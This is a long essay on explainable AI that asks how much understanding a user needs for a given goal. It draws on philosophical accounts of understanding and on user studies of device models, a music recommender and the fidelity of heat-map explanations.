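He uses counterfactual explanations to show what difference the goal makes. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it would have offered her a loan if she had earned £45,000 instead of £30,000. If she wants to contest the refusal, the explanation helps because she knows that the decision turned on her income and can check the figure. If she wants to get the loan next year, it could mislead her. Critics point out that counterfactual explanations ignore the real-world effects of a person's actions. For example, she might reach £45,000 by changing jobs, but then find that the model penalises people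 who have just started a job.

Working backwards from the goal can also lead to solutions other than explanations. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that researchers should pay less attention to making systems interpretable and more to what they want interpretability for. If the goal is a hiring system that doesn't discriminate, for example, statistics about whom it selects might help more than an explanation of how it ranks people. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, reply that some goals can't be reached without understanding. People can't properly oversee a system, for example, unless some of them understand it. This seems right, but it only covers goals that involve understanding from the start. For other goals, the means-end argument implies that an explanation may not be the right way to reach them.

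Buchholz's principle is more useful for choosing a kind of explanation than for deciding how much to explain. It is to adopt means that further an end, but an explanation can further an end without being enough to achieve it. The principle also gives us no way to choose between two helpful methods when one takes ten times the resources. To choose the right depth, we need to know how much understanding the task requires.

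### Knowing enough for a task

Kelp's explanation of this starts from the most anyone could understand. Kelp uses "full account" to mean all the truths that describe a phenomenon and all the truths about how it relates to other things. Someone has maximal understanding of the phenomenon if she knows its full account and her knowledge is as well connected as it could be. For the loan program, she would have to know both rules and their order, why the bank chose $40,000, how many people the program has refused, and much more.

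Kelp uses a case about litmus paper to explain why the connections matter. A man knows that a sample turned the paper red, that acids and only acids do this, that the sample was an acid, and that this is why the paper turned red. He seems to understand what happened fairly well. But suppose he heard each of these facts from a different person in a different language, and hasn't connected them. Kelp thinks the man would then understand little or nothing, and would understand hardly any more if he learned every other fact about the event in the same piecemeal way. An AI user who has read separate explanations of a dozen decisions could be in much the same position.

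The closer someone comes to maximal understanding, the better she understands. Kelp thinks many philosophers go wrong by starting with what it takes to understand something at all. They then set a standard so strict that it excludes people who clearly understand a little.

In ordinary speech, though, we often say that someone understands something without mentioning a degree. Kelp calls this outright understanding. He holds that such a statement is true in a context if the person knows enough to be sufficiently likely to succeed at the tasks the context calls for. So the same person, with the same knowledge, can count as understanding the geography of Scotland when primary school teachers are discussing her exam, but not when a committee is considering her for a professorship, because the committee has harder tasks in mind.

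Kelp adds that it is enough that the person *would* succeed with the necessary skills and in favourable conditions. He has in mind people like a dyslexic student who understands the material but can't show it in the usual ways. The same allowance is useful when testing explanations of AI. If a doctor misreads a system's chart because she is colour-blind, she needs a different chart, and her mistake is weak evidence of how well she understands the system.

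This fills a gap in the means-end argument. Whether a doctor understands a diagnostic system well enough depends on what she has to do with it, and she can meet that standard while being very far from understanding it fully. But Kelp doesn't say how to measure the distance from full understanding, or how likely "sufficiently likely" is.

### What else the context can change

Other philosophers agree that context sets the standard but disagree about what has to meet it. Wilkenfeld originally defined understanding as having a mental representation that one could usefully adjust, without mentioning a maximum. In this definition, context determines which hypothetical adjustments count and how useful they must be.

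*Muddy understanding* (Wilkenfeld, 2017) separates how accurately a person represents the world from how intelligible the representation is, which Wilkenfeld ties to what she can do with it. These two standards can conflict. *Explicating Objectual Understanding* (Baumberger, 2019) discusses a sixteenth-century astronomer who still put the Earth at the centre of the universe. The old theory was easier for him to use than Copernicus's, and at that time it also made better predictions. If only ability counted, he would have understood the motion of the planets better than a follower of Copernicus. Wilkenfeld finds this implausible, but Henk de Regt and Victor Gijsbers accept it. An AI user faces a similar choice when her options are a simple surrogate that she can use to make predictions and a more accurate account of the model that she can barely follow.

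On Baumberger's own account, a person understands a subject by means of a theory, which could be a climate model or a history book. She has to accept the theory enough to rely on it. How well she understands the subject then depends on how well she can use the theory, how well it fits the facts, and how good her reasons are for accepting it. The context determines how much of each she needs and how to trade them off. Scientists who want reliable projections of regional climate should prefer a more realistic model even if it is harder to grasp. In teaching, a model that is easier to grasp is often preferable even if it is less realistic.

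Baumberger doubts Kelp's idea that there is a maximum degree of understanding that is the same in every context. His doubt has some force for AI, since nobody can say how far a user is from knowing every truth about a large model. But we can apply Kelp's test for outright understanding without measuring that distance, by checking whether the user succeeds at her tasks. Baumberger acknowledges that his own account lacks a general rule for weighing its three measures against each other, and he expects people to rely on judgement.

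Morales Carbonell, in *Understanding Attribution*, goes further and proposes that context determines which measures apply, as well as how high someone has to score on them. One task might require only accurate beliefs, and another beliefs that are both accurate and coherent. He argues against always using the same list of measures and giving some of them no weight, because that would require a complete list of everything that could ever matter, and checking all of it every time would be wasteful.

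For any particular user, ignoring a measure is the same as giving it a weight of zero. But the proposal is a useful warning against treating all tests of understanding as easier or harder versions of the same test. An engineer who could pass the hard test of rebuilding a diagnostic system from memory might still fail the easier one of noticing that its advice is dangerous for a pregnant patient.

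Bachmann, in *The Epistemology of Understanding*, reaches a contextualist view by a different argument. He models understanding on theories of knowledge that require a person to be able to rule out only the alternatives relevant in the context. If this view is applied to AI, a loan officer might count as understanding why a system refused a loan until someone seriously suggests that the real reason was discrimination. To still count as understanding the refusal, she would then have to be able to rule that out.

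### Six abilities and a hiring system

Speith and colleagues reviewed how philosophy, psychology, education and several other fields treat understanding, and grouped the abilities they found into six clusters. They illustrate the clusters with an AI system that reads job applications and ranks the applicants, one of whom is called April. A hiring manager uses the ranking to decide whom to interview.

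| Ability | What the person can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising | Tell what an output stands for | The manager sees that April is ranked tenth |
| Assessing | Judge whether an output, or something else about the system, is inadequate | April judges whether her rejection was discriminatory |
| Predicting | Say roughly what the system will do with a given input | A job consultant expects April to rank well at this company |
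| Intervening | Change the input or the system to get a chosen result | April adds details to her application that will raise her rank |
| Explaining | Say what caused an output, or how the system works | The manager tells April how her education affected her rank |
| Designing | Specify the parts of a system and how they fit together | A developer builds a fair ranking system from scratch |

What April needs depends on her goal. If she wants to know whether the company treated her unfairly, she has to be able to assess what led to her rejection, particularly whether characteristics such as her sex played a part. If she wants an interview next time, she has to be able to intervene by changing her application, or gaining a skill and then listing it. A counterfactual explanation could help, ideally one that mentions only things she can change. If she is still deciding whether to apply, predicting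 her chances may be enough. None of these goals requires her to see any code.

To use the system, the manager only needs to know that a 10 next to April's name means she ranked tenth. But if the company wants to hold the manager responsible for the decisions, Speith and colleagues think the manager may need to understand how the system turns information about applicants into a rank. The manager may also have to explain to April why she was rejected and why it was reasonable to use the criteria behind her rank.

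Sam, an outside auditor, checks whether the system is fair by some agreed measure, such as whether it favours men and women equally often. He has to assess the statistics of its past decisions and predict whether future decisions will meet the same standard. He may not need to explain any individual ranking. Predicting future decisions is demanding, though, because next year's applicants may differ from this year's.

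If Sam finds that the system is unfair, a developer has to intervene on its inner workings. This takes more technical knowledge than changing an application, because the developer has to find out which parts to alter. She might even need the ability to design. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should make high-stakes decisions only with models simple enough to understand from the start, and someone has to design those models. Speith and colleagues don't count training a neural network as designing in this sense, because the developer never specifies how the finished network works.

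They arrange the abilities as a pyramid, with recognising at the bottom and designing at the top. Intervening and explaining share a level. Explaining requires putting knowledge into words, and intervening requires the practical know-how to change something, so a person can have either ability without the other.

The order isn't strict lower down either. Someone might be able to explain every step by which the system ranked April but know too little about the job to assess whether April deserved a better rank. How hard an ability is also depends on what the user applies it to, so checking whether one decision used a protected characteristic may be easier than checking whether the whole system is fair. Moving up the pyramid therefore doesn't always get a user closer to her goal, and Speith and colleagues say explanations should aim at the ability the goal requires.

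The pyramid is a proposed way to classify abilities. Researchers have already used most of its six abilities to test explanations, but Speith and colleagues know of no one who has tested designing. They worked out what April, Sam and the others need by reasoning about the example, without observing anyone, and they say more work is needed on which abilities serve which aims.

### Defining sufficient understanding

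Putting these ideas together, we can say that a user's understanding of a system is sufficient for a goal if it lets her reach that goal reliably enough over a stated range of situations. As a formula, it is sufficient if

$$P(\text{user } u \text{ reaches goal } g \text{ in a situation drawn from } S) \ge r$$

where *S* is the range of situations and *r* is the success rate we require. Her success also has to come from what she understands, so a user who gets the right answers from a colleague doesn't qualify.

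The loan program shows why we have to state all of this. Suppose 1,000 people apply. Of these, 100 have missed a payment, and another 180 have clean records but earn less than $40,000. The clerk, who has never heard of the income rule, predicts that the program will refuse the 100 and approve everyone else. He is right about 820 applicants, or 82%. His understanding is sufficient if we require a success rate of 80% over all applicants, but not if we require 90%. If he only deals with people who have missed payments, he is always right.

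The example also shows how an average can mislead, since the clerk passes at 80% although he is wrong about every low earner with a clean record. If it matters that those people get good advice, we should treat them as a separate range and set a success rate for them too. Which groups to separate and how high to set *r* depend on what happens to people when the user is wrong, and there is no formula for this.

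The "understanding requirement" that *Understanding-First AI Engineering* recommends to designers includes many of the same elements. It covers the recipient, the subject, the depth and the evidence, and adds why the understanding matters, what help the person may use, how much time and money to spend, when to revise the requirement, and who may do so. It doesn't explicitly include a success rate, although the assessment criteria could contain one.

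The item about permitted help improves on the bare definition. In one of the paper's examples, an operator has to interpret an unfamiliar operating condition, identify the relevant limit and justify calling in a specialist, but she may consult approved records. She needs to remember much less than an operator who has to do the same from memory. The paper also recommends that the assessor settle the criteria before the exercise begins, which makes it harder to relax them afterwards.

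Under such a requirement, Sam might have to identify which of 40 test versions of the ranking system are unfair to women, with no more than two mistakes. He could use the company's logs and any statistical software. He would have to repeat the test whenever the company retrained the system, and only the regulator could change the pass mark. This is much easier to check than a requirement that the auditor "understand the system". But nobody yet knows whether such requirements help in practice. The paper tries its approach on two hypothetical cases, and its authors judged the results themselves.

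### Objections

One problem is that people often don't know their goals in advance. Buchholz says we can judge whether a method is suitable only if someone has first specified the goal in enough detail. But April may begin by wondering why she was turned down, then suspect discrimination, then decide she would rather improve her application. Morales Carbonell observes that people who set out to understand something rarely have precise criteria in mind, and settle on them as they go. Sometimes they raise their standards because they have learned enough to notice what they are missing.

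Designers can partly deal with this by revising their requirements when goals change. Abilities also carry over between goals. If April can assess what led to her rejection, that will help her whether she complains or reapplies. But the objection shows that people who can't foresee their goals have a reason to want more understanding than any one goal would need. The programmer who knows both rules and their order can deal with an unexpected fault. For someone in her position, the sensible goal is to be ready for a wide range of problems, which takes more depth.

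Understanding can also change what people want. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* gives the example of a person who reconsiders which career to pursue once she understands where different careers would lead. Her goal can't have fixed how much she needed to understand, because she didn't settle on it until she understood. We could fairly reply that working out what she wants was her goal all along, but it is hard to say in advance how much understanding such a goal requires.

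A more worrying objection is that companies might choose goals that are easy to meet, since Buchholz's principle doesn't specify whose goals count. If a company wants rejected applicants to stop complaining, any explanation that makes them stop is good enough under the principle. The company could then survey the applicants, find that they were satisfied, and report that its explanations had worked. Speith and colleagues warn that when the company's and the applicant's interests conflict, the company may have an incentive to give misleading explanations that leave people falsely confident.

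The definition above requires the user to succeed at something, so a company can't count an explanation as working just because users feel satisfied. Speith and colleagues likewise rule out self-reports as a measure of understanding. But a company could still choose a trivial task, such as having applicants repeat back the reason it gave them. To prevent this, someone other than the company has to choose, or at least approve, the goal.

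The means-end argument takes goals as given, so it can't settle who should choose them. Which goals a rejected applicant is entitled to pursue is a moral and legal question. Buchholz complained in 2022 that neither the EU's data protection regulation nor the draft of its AI Act spelled out what their transparency rules were supposed to help people understand. When a law leaves this open, companies can decide it themselves.

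Speith and colleagues also answer the objection that people can have an ability without understanding. They argue that someone who parrots an explanation, or who predicts a system by luck because it has only a few possible outputs, doesn't really have the ability, and that a careful test would show this. Such a test could ask people to put the explanation in their own words, or to predict a range of new cases. Someone who guesses at random between approval and refusal has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten applicants in a row right.

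Memorising a table is harder to rule out. Someone could memorise a table of 600,002 rows showing what the loan program does for every whole-dollar income up to $300,000, with and without a missed payment. She would pass any prediction test within that range, however many new cases it included. On Kelp's account she would understand very little, because the rows aren't connected in her mind. But if the context only calls for predictions in that range, his test for outright understanding seems to count her as understanding the program.

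A later account by Wilkenfeld, which Morales Carbonell quotes, handles the case better. It measures understanding by how much useful information a person can generate from a short and accurate description. The programmer gets every answer from two rules, while the memoriser needs 600,002 rows and still can't say what happens at $300,001. If the bank raised its cut-off to $45,000, the programmer would have to change one number, but the memoriser would have to relearn thousands of rows without knowing which ones.

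Someone could therefore use the table to predict the system's outputs without understanding it much. This rarely matters in practice with large AI models, because they have too many possible inputs for anyone to memorise. Even a 10 by 10 image of black and white pixels can take 2<sup>100</sup> forms, more than a million trillion trillion. Anyone who can reliably predict a classifier's output across a wide range of such images must have noticed some pattern in what it does. Memorisation remains a concern for small systems and narrow tests, where testers should include cases that nobody could have prepared for.

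Finally, some people want to understand things for their own sake, though the argument's opening premise seems to deny this. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* gives the example of someone who studies an AI-generated proof out of curiosity, and counts this as a purpose in its own right. The paper says understanding would still be worth having even if AI systems produced and checked results so reliably that human involvement no longer improved them.

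The argument can accommodate this by treating understanding as one of the ends people have. Buchholz already allows that someone may want an explanation only in order to understand. But then the goal no longer sets a depth. Maria can stop once she knows how to get her loan, whereas a curious person has no task by which to judge when she has understood enough. A partial but accurate understanding can still satisfy her, and she may have other things to do with her time. She decides how far to go, so a designer can't work out the right depth by asking what she needs the explanation for.

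## When knowing how a device works helps people use it

Operating a device is a good first test of the idea that a person's goal determines how much she needs to understand, because it is usually obvious whether she has got the device to work. *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (Kieras and Bovair, 1983) starts from two strong but opposing intuitions. One is that people who know how a device works inside will be much better at operating it. The other is that this knowledge is hardly ever useful. The telephone seems to support the second, since almost everyone can dial an overseas call but very few people know how the network connects it.

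Kieras and Bovair proposed that knowing how a device works helps only when it lets people infer how to operate it. If so, the knowledge can be quite superficial, as long as it is relevant to the steps they have to work out. To test this, Kieras and Bovair needed a device that was new to everyone.

### Learning a control panel

The device was a panel with a power switch, two push buttons, four indicator lights, and a selector that could be set to "main", "secondary" or neutral. A computer simulated the equipment behind the panel. People had to make one of the lights flash. Normally, they could do this by turning on the power, setting the selector to main or secondary, and pressing the matching button.

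Twenty people learned to operate the panel by rote. Another twenty first studied a "device model", a diagram with a written description of what was supposedly inside. It presented the panel as the controls of a phaser, a weapon on the starship in *Star Trek*. Power flowed from the ship into an energy booster, then into a main and a secondary accumulator that stored it, and finally from the selected accumulator to the phaser. The booster and the main accumulator each had a light that came on if the part was working and receiving power. The description said little about how the parts worked. People had to get every question right on a quiz about it before continuing.

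Both groups then had the same training in ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. They took two tests the same day and a third about a week later.

| Measure | Rote group | Device model group |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 270 seconds | 194 seconds |
| Correct procedures over all three tests | 67% | 80% |
| Correct procedures after a week | 71% | 79% |
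| Shortcuts after a week, where one was possible | 16% | 48% |
| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 20.1 seconds | 16.8 seconds |

The benefit varied widely between procedures. The device model significantly shortened learning for only three of the ten. Two of those were the first procedures in which one accumulator failed and people had to switch to the other. The rote group took 380 seconds on average to learn one of them, and the device model group took 137. If you think of the panel as two accumulators feeding one weapon, the obvious response when the first fails is to try the second, whereas if you have only learned a sequence of switch settings, you have to memorise another, longer one. When everything worked and people only had to fire from the main accumulator, the groups did almost equally well a week later, at 95% and 99% correct.

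The shortcuts also depended on knowing what was inside the device. Some of the taught procedures were deliberately wasteful and had people go through every step of firing even after a light had shown that firing couldn't work. For example, if the booster's light stayed off, neither accumulator could be getting power, so the operator could report the fault immediately.

People didn't always draw the conclusions that the device model allowed. If the main accumulator's light was on but the phaser wouldn't fire from it, the phaser itself had to be broken, so trying the secondary accumulator was pointless. Most people in both groups tried it anyway. The device model group was also more prone to concluding, without pressing the first button to check, that the phaser couldn't fire. This mistake accounted for 28% of its errors, compared with 5% of the rote group's. Kieras and Bovair take this as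 evidence that the *Star Trek* story hadn't simply made people try harder, since extra effort should have reduced every kind of error.

If the device model helps by letting people infer the procedures, it should help even more when nobody teaches them any. Kieras and Bovair therefore had ten people work out how to operate the panel while thinking aloud, five of them with the device model. Those five took an average of 7.4 actions to find their first procedure, which needs at least seven. One of them first pressed a button with the power off, on the wrong but sensible guess that the accumulators might still hold some charge. Four of the five people without the model began with the secondary setting, and took an average of 26 actions to find a procedure that needs five. They tried the controls from left to right or went through the combinations, and some suspected the experimenters of tricking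 them.

People without the device model eventually caught up. On their first run through the malfunctions, they took 23.1 actions per situation, compared with 9.2 for people with the model. By the last run, the figures were 8.2 and 8.4. So people could learn to run this panel efficiently without knowing how it worked, provided they could make plenty of mistakes first. Those mistakes matter less on a laboratory panel than on a machine that a wrong setting could damage.

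### Which part of the explanation helped

The description of the phaser contained an entertaining story, some reasons why the parts were there, and an account of what was connected to what. *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* (Kieras, 1984) reports an experiment with 30 people that tested which of these had helped.

One group studied a description much like the original. A second group read about the same connections without the story or any account of what the parts did, so the phaser became a "pulser" and the accumulators became "activators". A third group read only the story and its invented physics, including antimatter and "energon rings". Their text was of similar length but didn't mention the controls or the paths the power took. These three groups had to pass a quiz on what they had read. A fourth group read no description. Everyone then tried to make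 the light flash in ten situations, some with malfunctions.

People who knew the connections needed 6.3 actions on average, whether or not they had the story. People with no description needed 24.3, and people who had studied only the invented physics needed 17.7. The story and its physics had no statistically significant effect. With only five people in each of the last two groups, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but the connections clearly helped far more.

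Kieras calls this useful information the system's topology. It covers which controls and lights sit on which paths, and users combine it with the simple idea that power flows along those paths. He also wrote a computer simulation that could infer the procedures from only the topology and some general rules about flow. It predicted longer pauses before steps that took more inference, and people's response times supported its predictions.

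This suggests a refinement to the claim that a person's goal sets how deep her knowledge needs to be. For operating the panel, knowing the right facts mattered more than knowing deep ones. Someone could know a great deal about energon rings and still have to search for the right switch, while someone who had no idea what an "activator" was could operate the panel almost perfectly. The programmer's knowledge of the order of the rules in the bank's loan program was of the same sort. But a technician repairing a broken accumulator would need to know what was inside it.

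### Routine use and the unexpected

Kieras and Bovair expected a device model to be useful mainly when people can't rely on procedures they have already learned. This happens when they are new to a device, when it breaks down, when they want it to do something new, or when they have forgotten the steps. They thought it might have no value in other situations. A telephone, for example, needs only a few procedures, and most of them are obvious from the task.

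In a 1983 study, Frank Halasz and Thomas Moran looked at how people used a calculator that holds numbers in a stack. Teaching people how the stack worked made little difference on routine problems but helped them with novel ones.

*Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a review of early research on what software users know, describes how much people can do with memorised sequences. They learn the commands for common jobs and stick notes to the side of the screen for the ones they forget. Even experienced calculator users disagreed about when a calculator performs the calculation. Some thought it happens after each number, and others thought it happens only after the equals key. In one study of the UNIX operating system, 20 of the 400 commands accounted for about 70% of use.

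The review also reports that even skilled users spend at least a quarter of their time making errors and recovering from them. If so, unexpected situations are a regular part of use, and a person who knows only the steps will often find that none of them fits. She may still do fine if she can start again or ask a colleague.

### Teaching people how a music recommender works

A music recommender is harder to learn about than a control panel because it has no light that flashes when the user does something right, and it changes as it learns the user's tastes. In *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues studied whether people could steer a recommender better if they knew how it worked. They built an internet radio service that started from one artist and looked for similar ones. Listeners could correct it by rating songs or by giving it guidelines, such as to prefer garage rock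 or never play anything from the 1980s.

The 62 participants, only one of whom knew any computer science, used the service at home over five days. All had a 15-minute tutorial on the controls. About half had another 15 minutes on how the system chose songs, which covered where it got its descriptions of artists and how it used the words in them to judge similarity. Someone who knows this can work out that an unusual word like "Merseybeat" will steer the system better than a common one like "oldies".

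The extra teaching clearly improved people's understanding. People who received it scored higher on six multiple-choice questions about how to get a given result from the system, both on the first day and on the fifth. The others didn't improve significantly by using the system, although their average confidence in their understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 on a 7-point scale, about the same as the taught group's. With the control panel, by contrast, people without a device model caught up by trial and error. A likely reason is that they could see at once whether they had succeeded, whereas a listener can't tell from a disappointing song which of her beliefs about the system is wrong.

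The evidence that understanding the system got people better music is much weaker. The taught group was not significantly more satisfied with its playlists (*p* = .129), and how well people understood the system at the end didn't predict their satisfaction either. Kulesza and colleagues did find that people whose understanding improved most over the five days were more likely to say that adjusting the system had been worth the effort (*p* = .041). These people also tended to be more satisfied with their playlists. The paper's abstract calls this second result significant, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold (*p* = .053). In both cases, improvement accounted for only 6% or 7% of the variation between people.

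It is also unclear whether people made better adjustments because they understood more, or learned from adjustments that happened to work. Kulesza and colleagues favour the first explanation, because people who adjusted the system more also improved more in the taught group but not in the other. But we would see the same pattern if people needed the extra teaching before they could learn from their adjustments.

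Some listeners wanted more music than the service had, a problem that understanding the system better could not solve. The service had songs by about 5,300 artists, while the commercial service Pandora had over 80,000. One participant liked the system but complained of needing more music.

### Truer explanations and fuller explanations

A researcher gave the extra teaching in person, which isn't practical for most software. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) studied written explanations instead, and distinguished two ways they can fall short. An explanation is sound if its description of the system is true, and complete if it covers the whole system. Soundness is close to what others call fidelity.

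Their recommender first picked artists by finding people with similar tastes among about 200,000 listeners. It then picked songs by combining the predictions of 100 decision trees, which are branching series of tests on features such as tempo and loudness. The soundest explanation showed a sample of the real trees. A less sound one showed a single tree fitted to imitate all 100, and the least sound explanation showed a tree that used only one feature. The most complete explanations listed more of the similar listeners and added a flow chart of the whole process.

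Seventeen people with no background in computer science each received explanations with one of four combinations of soundness and completeness. They listened to up to eight recommended songs, and after each one a researcher asked why they thought the system had chosen it. The researchers scored each participant's understanding from 0 to 10. Three of the top four scores came from people whose explanations were both very sound and very complete, while most people whose explanations were medium on both scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the medium version to work best because the fullest version might overwhelm people.

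Highly sound explanations helped little when they were incomplete. People who saw the real trees but little of the rest were among those with the worst understanding, and one said at the end that she was still trying to grasp the page of trees. The two groups that saw the real trees expressed about twice as much uncertainty or need for more detail as the others. The flow chart was less popular than the explanations of particular songs, but half the people who referred to it described the recommendation process correctly, a higher share than for any other explanation. Much like the phaser diagram, the flow chart showed how the parts fitted together without explaining each one.

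With four or five people in each group, a single unusual participant could have changed the ranking, so these results are only suggestive. The study also scored what people could say about the recommender, not how well they could steer it. Kulesza and colleagues found that people who understood it better were slightly less satisfied with its recommendations, and suggest that dissatisfied people may have had more reason to learn. Every participant at some point assumed that the system used information it didn't have, such as the tone of a singer's voice, although they all had a complete list of what it used.

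### The cost of learning more

In the first phaser experiment, people spent an average of 1,141 seconds, or about 19 minutes, learning the device model. Knowing the model then saved them about 760 seconds over the ten procedures, so they finished training more than six minutes later than they would have without it. At that average of 76 seconds saved per procedure, they would have had to learn about 15 procedures to make up the time.

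The device model group could also have made up the time by operating the panel faster afterwards. They were about 3.2 seconds faster per correct procedure, so recovering the missing six minutes would have taken roughly 120 uses. Learning the model would not be worth the time for someone who will use a device twice. It could still be worth it for someone who has to keep the device running during a breakdown, because it could help them get the procedure right at all. Kieras and Bovair also warn that people can learn a device model wrongly and perform worse as a result, and that some systems may be too complex for learning a device model to help.

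How much attention an explanation takes is harder to measure. The people who had the extra 15 minutes on the radio service didn't report significantly more mental effort when they used it. In the 2013 study, people with the most complete explanations thought learning about the system was more worth the effort than people with less complete ones did. The three lowest ratings of trust in the explanations came from people who saw only the simplified one, a tree with one feature. One of them couldn't see why the system kept going back to loudness. Their distrust was partly justified, since the real system used several features.

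These studies are over ten years old, and it isn't clear how well they apply to current AI assistants. *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2024) noted that there had been little research on the mental models people form of dialogue systems that carry out tasks for them, or on how those models affect use. It also raised the possibility of adapting the system to different users' expectations, which might leave them with less to learn.

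If the phaser results apply to AI assistants, the most useful facts to teach users would be ones like whether an assistant can search the web and see their earlier conversations. Users could then work out why it gave an outdated answer, or why it didn't use what they had told it last week, without knowing anything about neural networks. But developers can change an assistant at any time, whereas the phaser panel always worked the same way, so users might have to relearn some of these facts.

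## Predicting a classifier from imperfect explanations

The description of the phaser panel was accurate, and people could see from the flashing light whether they had operated it properly. Users of AI classifiers often have neither advantage. Explanations of an opaque model only approximate it, and users may have to predict its output without seeing the result, as the consultant does when advising April on where to apply. How accurate does an explanation have to be for people to predict a model's output from it?

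The usual test is forward simulation, in which people predict a model's output for a given input. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this test with explanations at four levels of fidelity, which they call correctness.

### Ruling out other ways to pass

A prediction test is only evidence of understanding if people can't pass it without understanding the classifier. One way they could is by classifying the images themselves. If a classifier usually recognises huskies, anyone who knows what a husky looks like can predict its output fairly well while knowing nothing about how it works.

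In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models in place of human participants to predict a classifier's outputs. They gave a language model the category names but no explanations or examples of the classifier's predictions. The classifier was wrong about half of the test texts, so a participant who always gave the true category would have scored 50%. The language model scored over 70% on several datasets, so it also predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Presumably the same texts confused both. Adding explanations changed the language model's predictions only slightly.

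Researchers can prevent this by calling the categories "Class 0" and "Class 1", but then an explanation can reveal what those labels mean. Poché and colleagues tried a dummy explanation that just named the category the classifier had chosen. From it, the language model could learn that Class 0 meant "surgeon" and then predict the classifier's choices using its own knowledge. This dummy did better than every real method they compared it with, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

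Baer and colleagues designed their task to block both routes. Participants saw a jagged curve with unlabelled axes and predicted whether an AI would put it in Class A or Class B. The researchers had generated each curve as a random walk of 200 points, then added a 30-point-wide peak for Class A or valley for Class B at any position. The random walk had its own peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people couldn't easily see which one had been added. A heat map over the curve marked where the added feature was. Its position didn't reveal the class, because peaks and valleys were equally likely to be anywhere, so participants still had to look at the highlighted part of the curve and work out what determined the class.

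The researchers simulated the AI, using the class they had given each curve as its "decision". They therefore knew exactly what a perfect explanation would highlight, which nobody knows for a trained neural network. They lowered the fidelity by sliding the highlighted region sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the feature. At 70%, the region was nine points out of place on a 200-point curve. Every explanation had the same kind of noise and blur, so the bad ones looked as convincing as the good ones.

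The 200 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree, and each saw heat maps of only one fidelity. They practised on 20 curves and learned the AI's decision after each one. They then predicted its decisions on another 20, with heat maps but no feedback. Guessing would get half of them right on average.

### How accuracy fell

| Fidelity | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Described the real rule afterwards |
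|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

Baer and colleagues planned five comparisons between these groups and ran two tests on each. Let *d* be the true drop in mean accuracy from the higher fidelity to the lower. They used the first test to check whether the data ruled out *d* ≤ 0, which would establish that accuracy fell. They used the second to check whether the data ruled out *d* ≥ 0.10, which would establish that any fall was smaller than two extra mistakes in 20. They needed the second test because failing to detect a drop doesn't show that there isn't one.

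| Change in fidelity | Observed drop | 95% confidence interval | Drop detected? | Drop of .10 or more ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% to 85% | .066 | −.017 to .148 | No (*p* = .059) | No (*p* = .206) |
| 100% to 70% | .146 | .070 to .222 | Yes (*p* < .001) | No |
| 100% to 55% | .165 | .090 to .240 | Yes (*p* < .001) | No |
| 85% to 70% | .081 | .019 to .142 | Yes (*p* = .006) | No |
| 70% to 55% | .019 | −.032 to .070 | No (*p* = .232) | Yes (*p* = .001) |

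Explanations at 70% were clearly worse than perfect ones, but the comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. The true drop between those two could be zero or nearly .15, so the result doesn't show that 85% is good enough.

Baer and colleagues think the results point to a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100% fidelity, below which losing more fidelity makes no difference, because accuracy fell and then levelled off. But accuracy could hardly have fallen much further. At 70% fidelity, people were already close to the .5 they would get by guessing, and another drop of .10 would have left them below that. The two drops before accuracy levelled off were also about the same size, at .066 and .081. A steady decline that stops once people are guessing would produce much the same averages as a threshold.

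The number of people who found the rule is better evidence of an abrupt change. About as many participants described the rule at 85% fidelity as at 100%, but almost nobody did at 70%. Slightly misplaced maps may still let people discover the rule and only make it harder to apply, while badly misplaced maps may prevent them from discovering it. One could test this by training people on perfect maps and then giving them maps at 70%, but in this study each person saw maps of the same fidelity throughout.

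Even if there is a threshold, we can't yet use it as a standard for real explanations. The percentages measure how much a highlight overlaps one known feature. For real models, researchers usually estimate fidelity by removing the parts of the input that an explanation marks as important and seeing how much the output changes. Nobody knows what score on that test corresponds to 85% overlap. The study also had no group without explanations, so we can't tell whether a map at 70% is useless or distracting.

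### Why half the group did well

At full fidelity, accuracy averaged .690 but had two peaks, with some participants predicting nearly everything correctly and others staying near chance. Twenty-three of the 51 got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right. A person who guesses has about a 0.6% chance of doing that, so luck can't explain so many high scores. At 70% and 55% fidelity, nobody got more than 15 right. Lower fidelity mostly reduced the number of people who predicted well, rather than making everyone slightly less accurate.

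If we require an 80% success rate, the same perfect explanation was sufficient for 23 of the 51 people. Baer and colleagues can't say why it worked for some people and not others. When asked what pattern the AI used, six people at full fidelity described only the heat map, giving answers like "focused on the hot areas". They may not have realised they were supposed to look at the curve underneath. Others may not have tried very hard, which is difficult to check in an online study that took most people about 12 minutes.

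A heat map also leaves users to work out what matters in the area it highlights, as with the one that highlighted a young adult's teeth. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, had already suspected that this was a serious limitation. They recruited 1,150 people to learn from heat maps of photographs and then predict a classifier's labels for new photographs without maps. In one task, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background. By the third session, people who had studied the most helpful maps predicted 84% of its labels, compared with 63% for people who had seen no maps. Some of the maps also helped in a task about leaves. But none of the six heat-map methods significantly helped people predict a classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

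Colin and colleagues suggest that the foxes were harder because the highlighted parts looked similar in both species. Across the three tasks, maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This is only a correlation, but the explanation is plausible. In the study by Baer and colleagues, participants had only two things to find under the highlight, and more than half scored below 80%.

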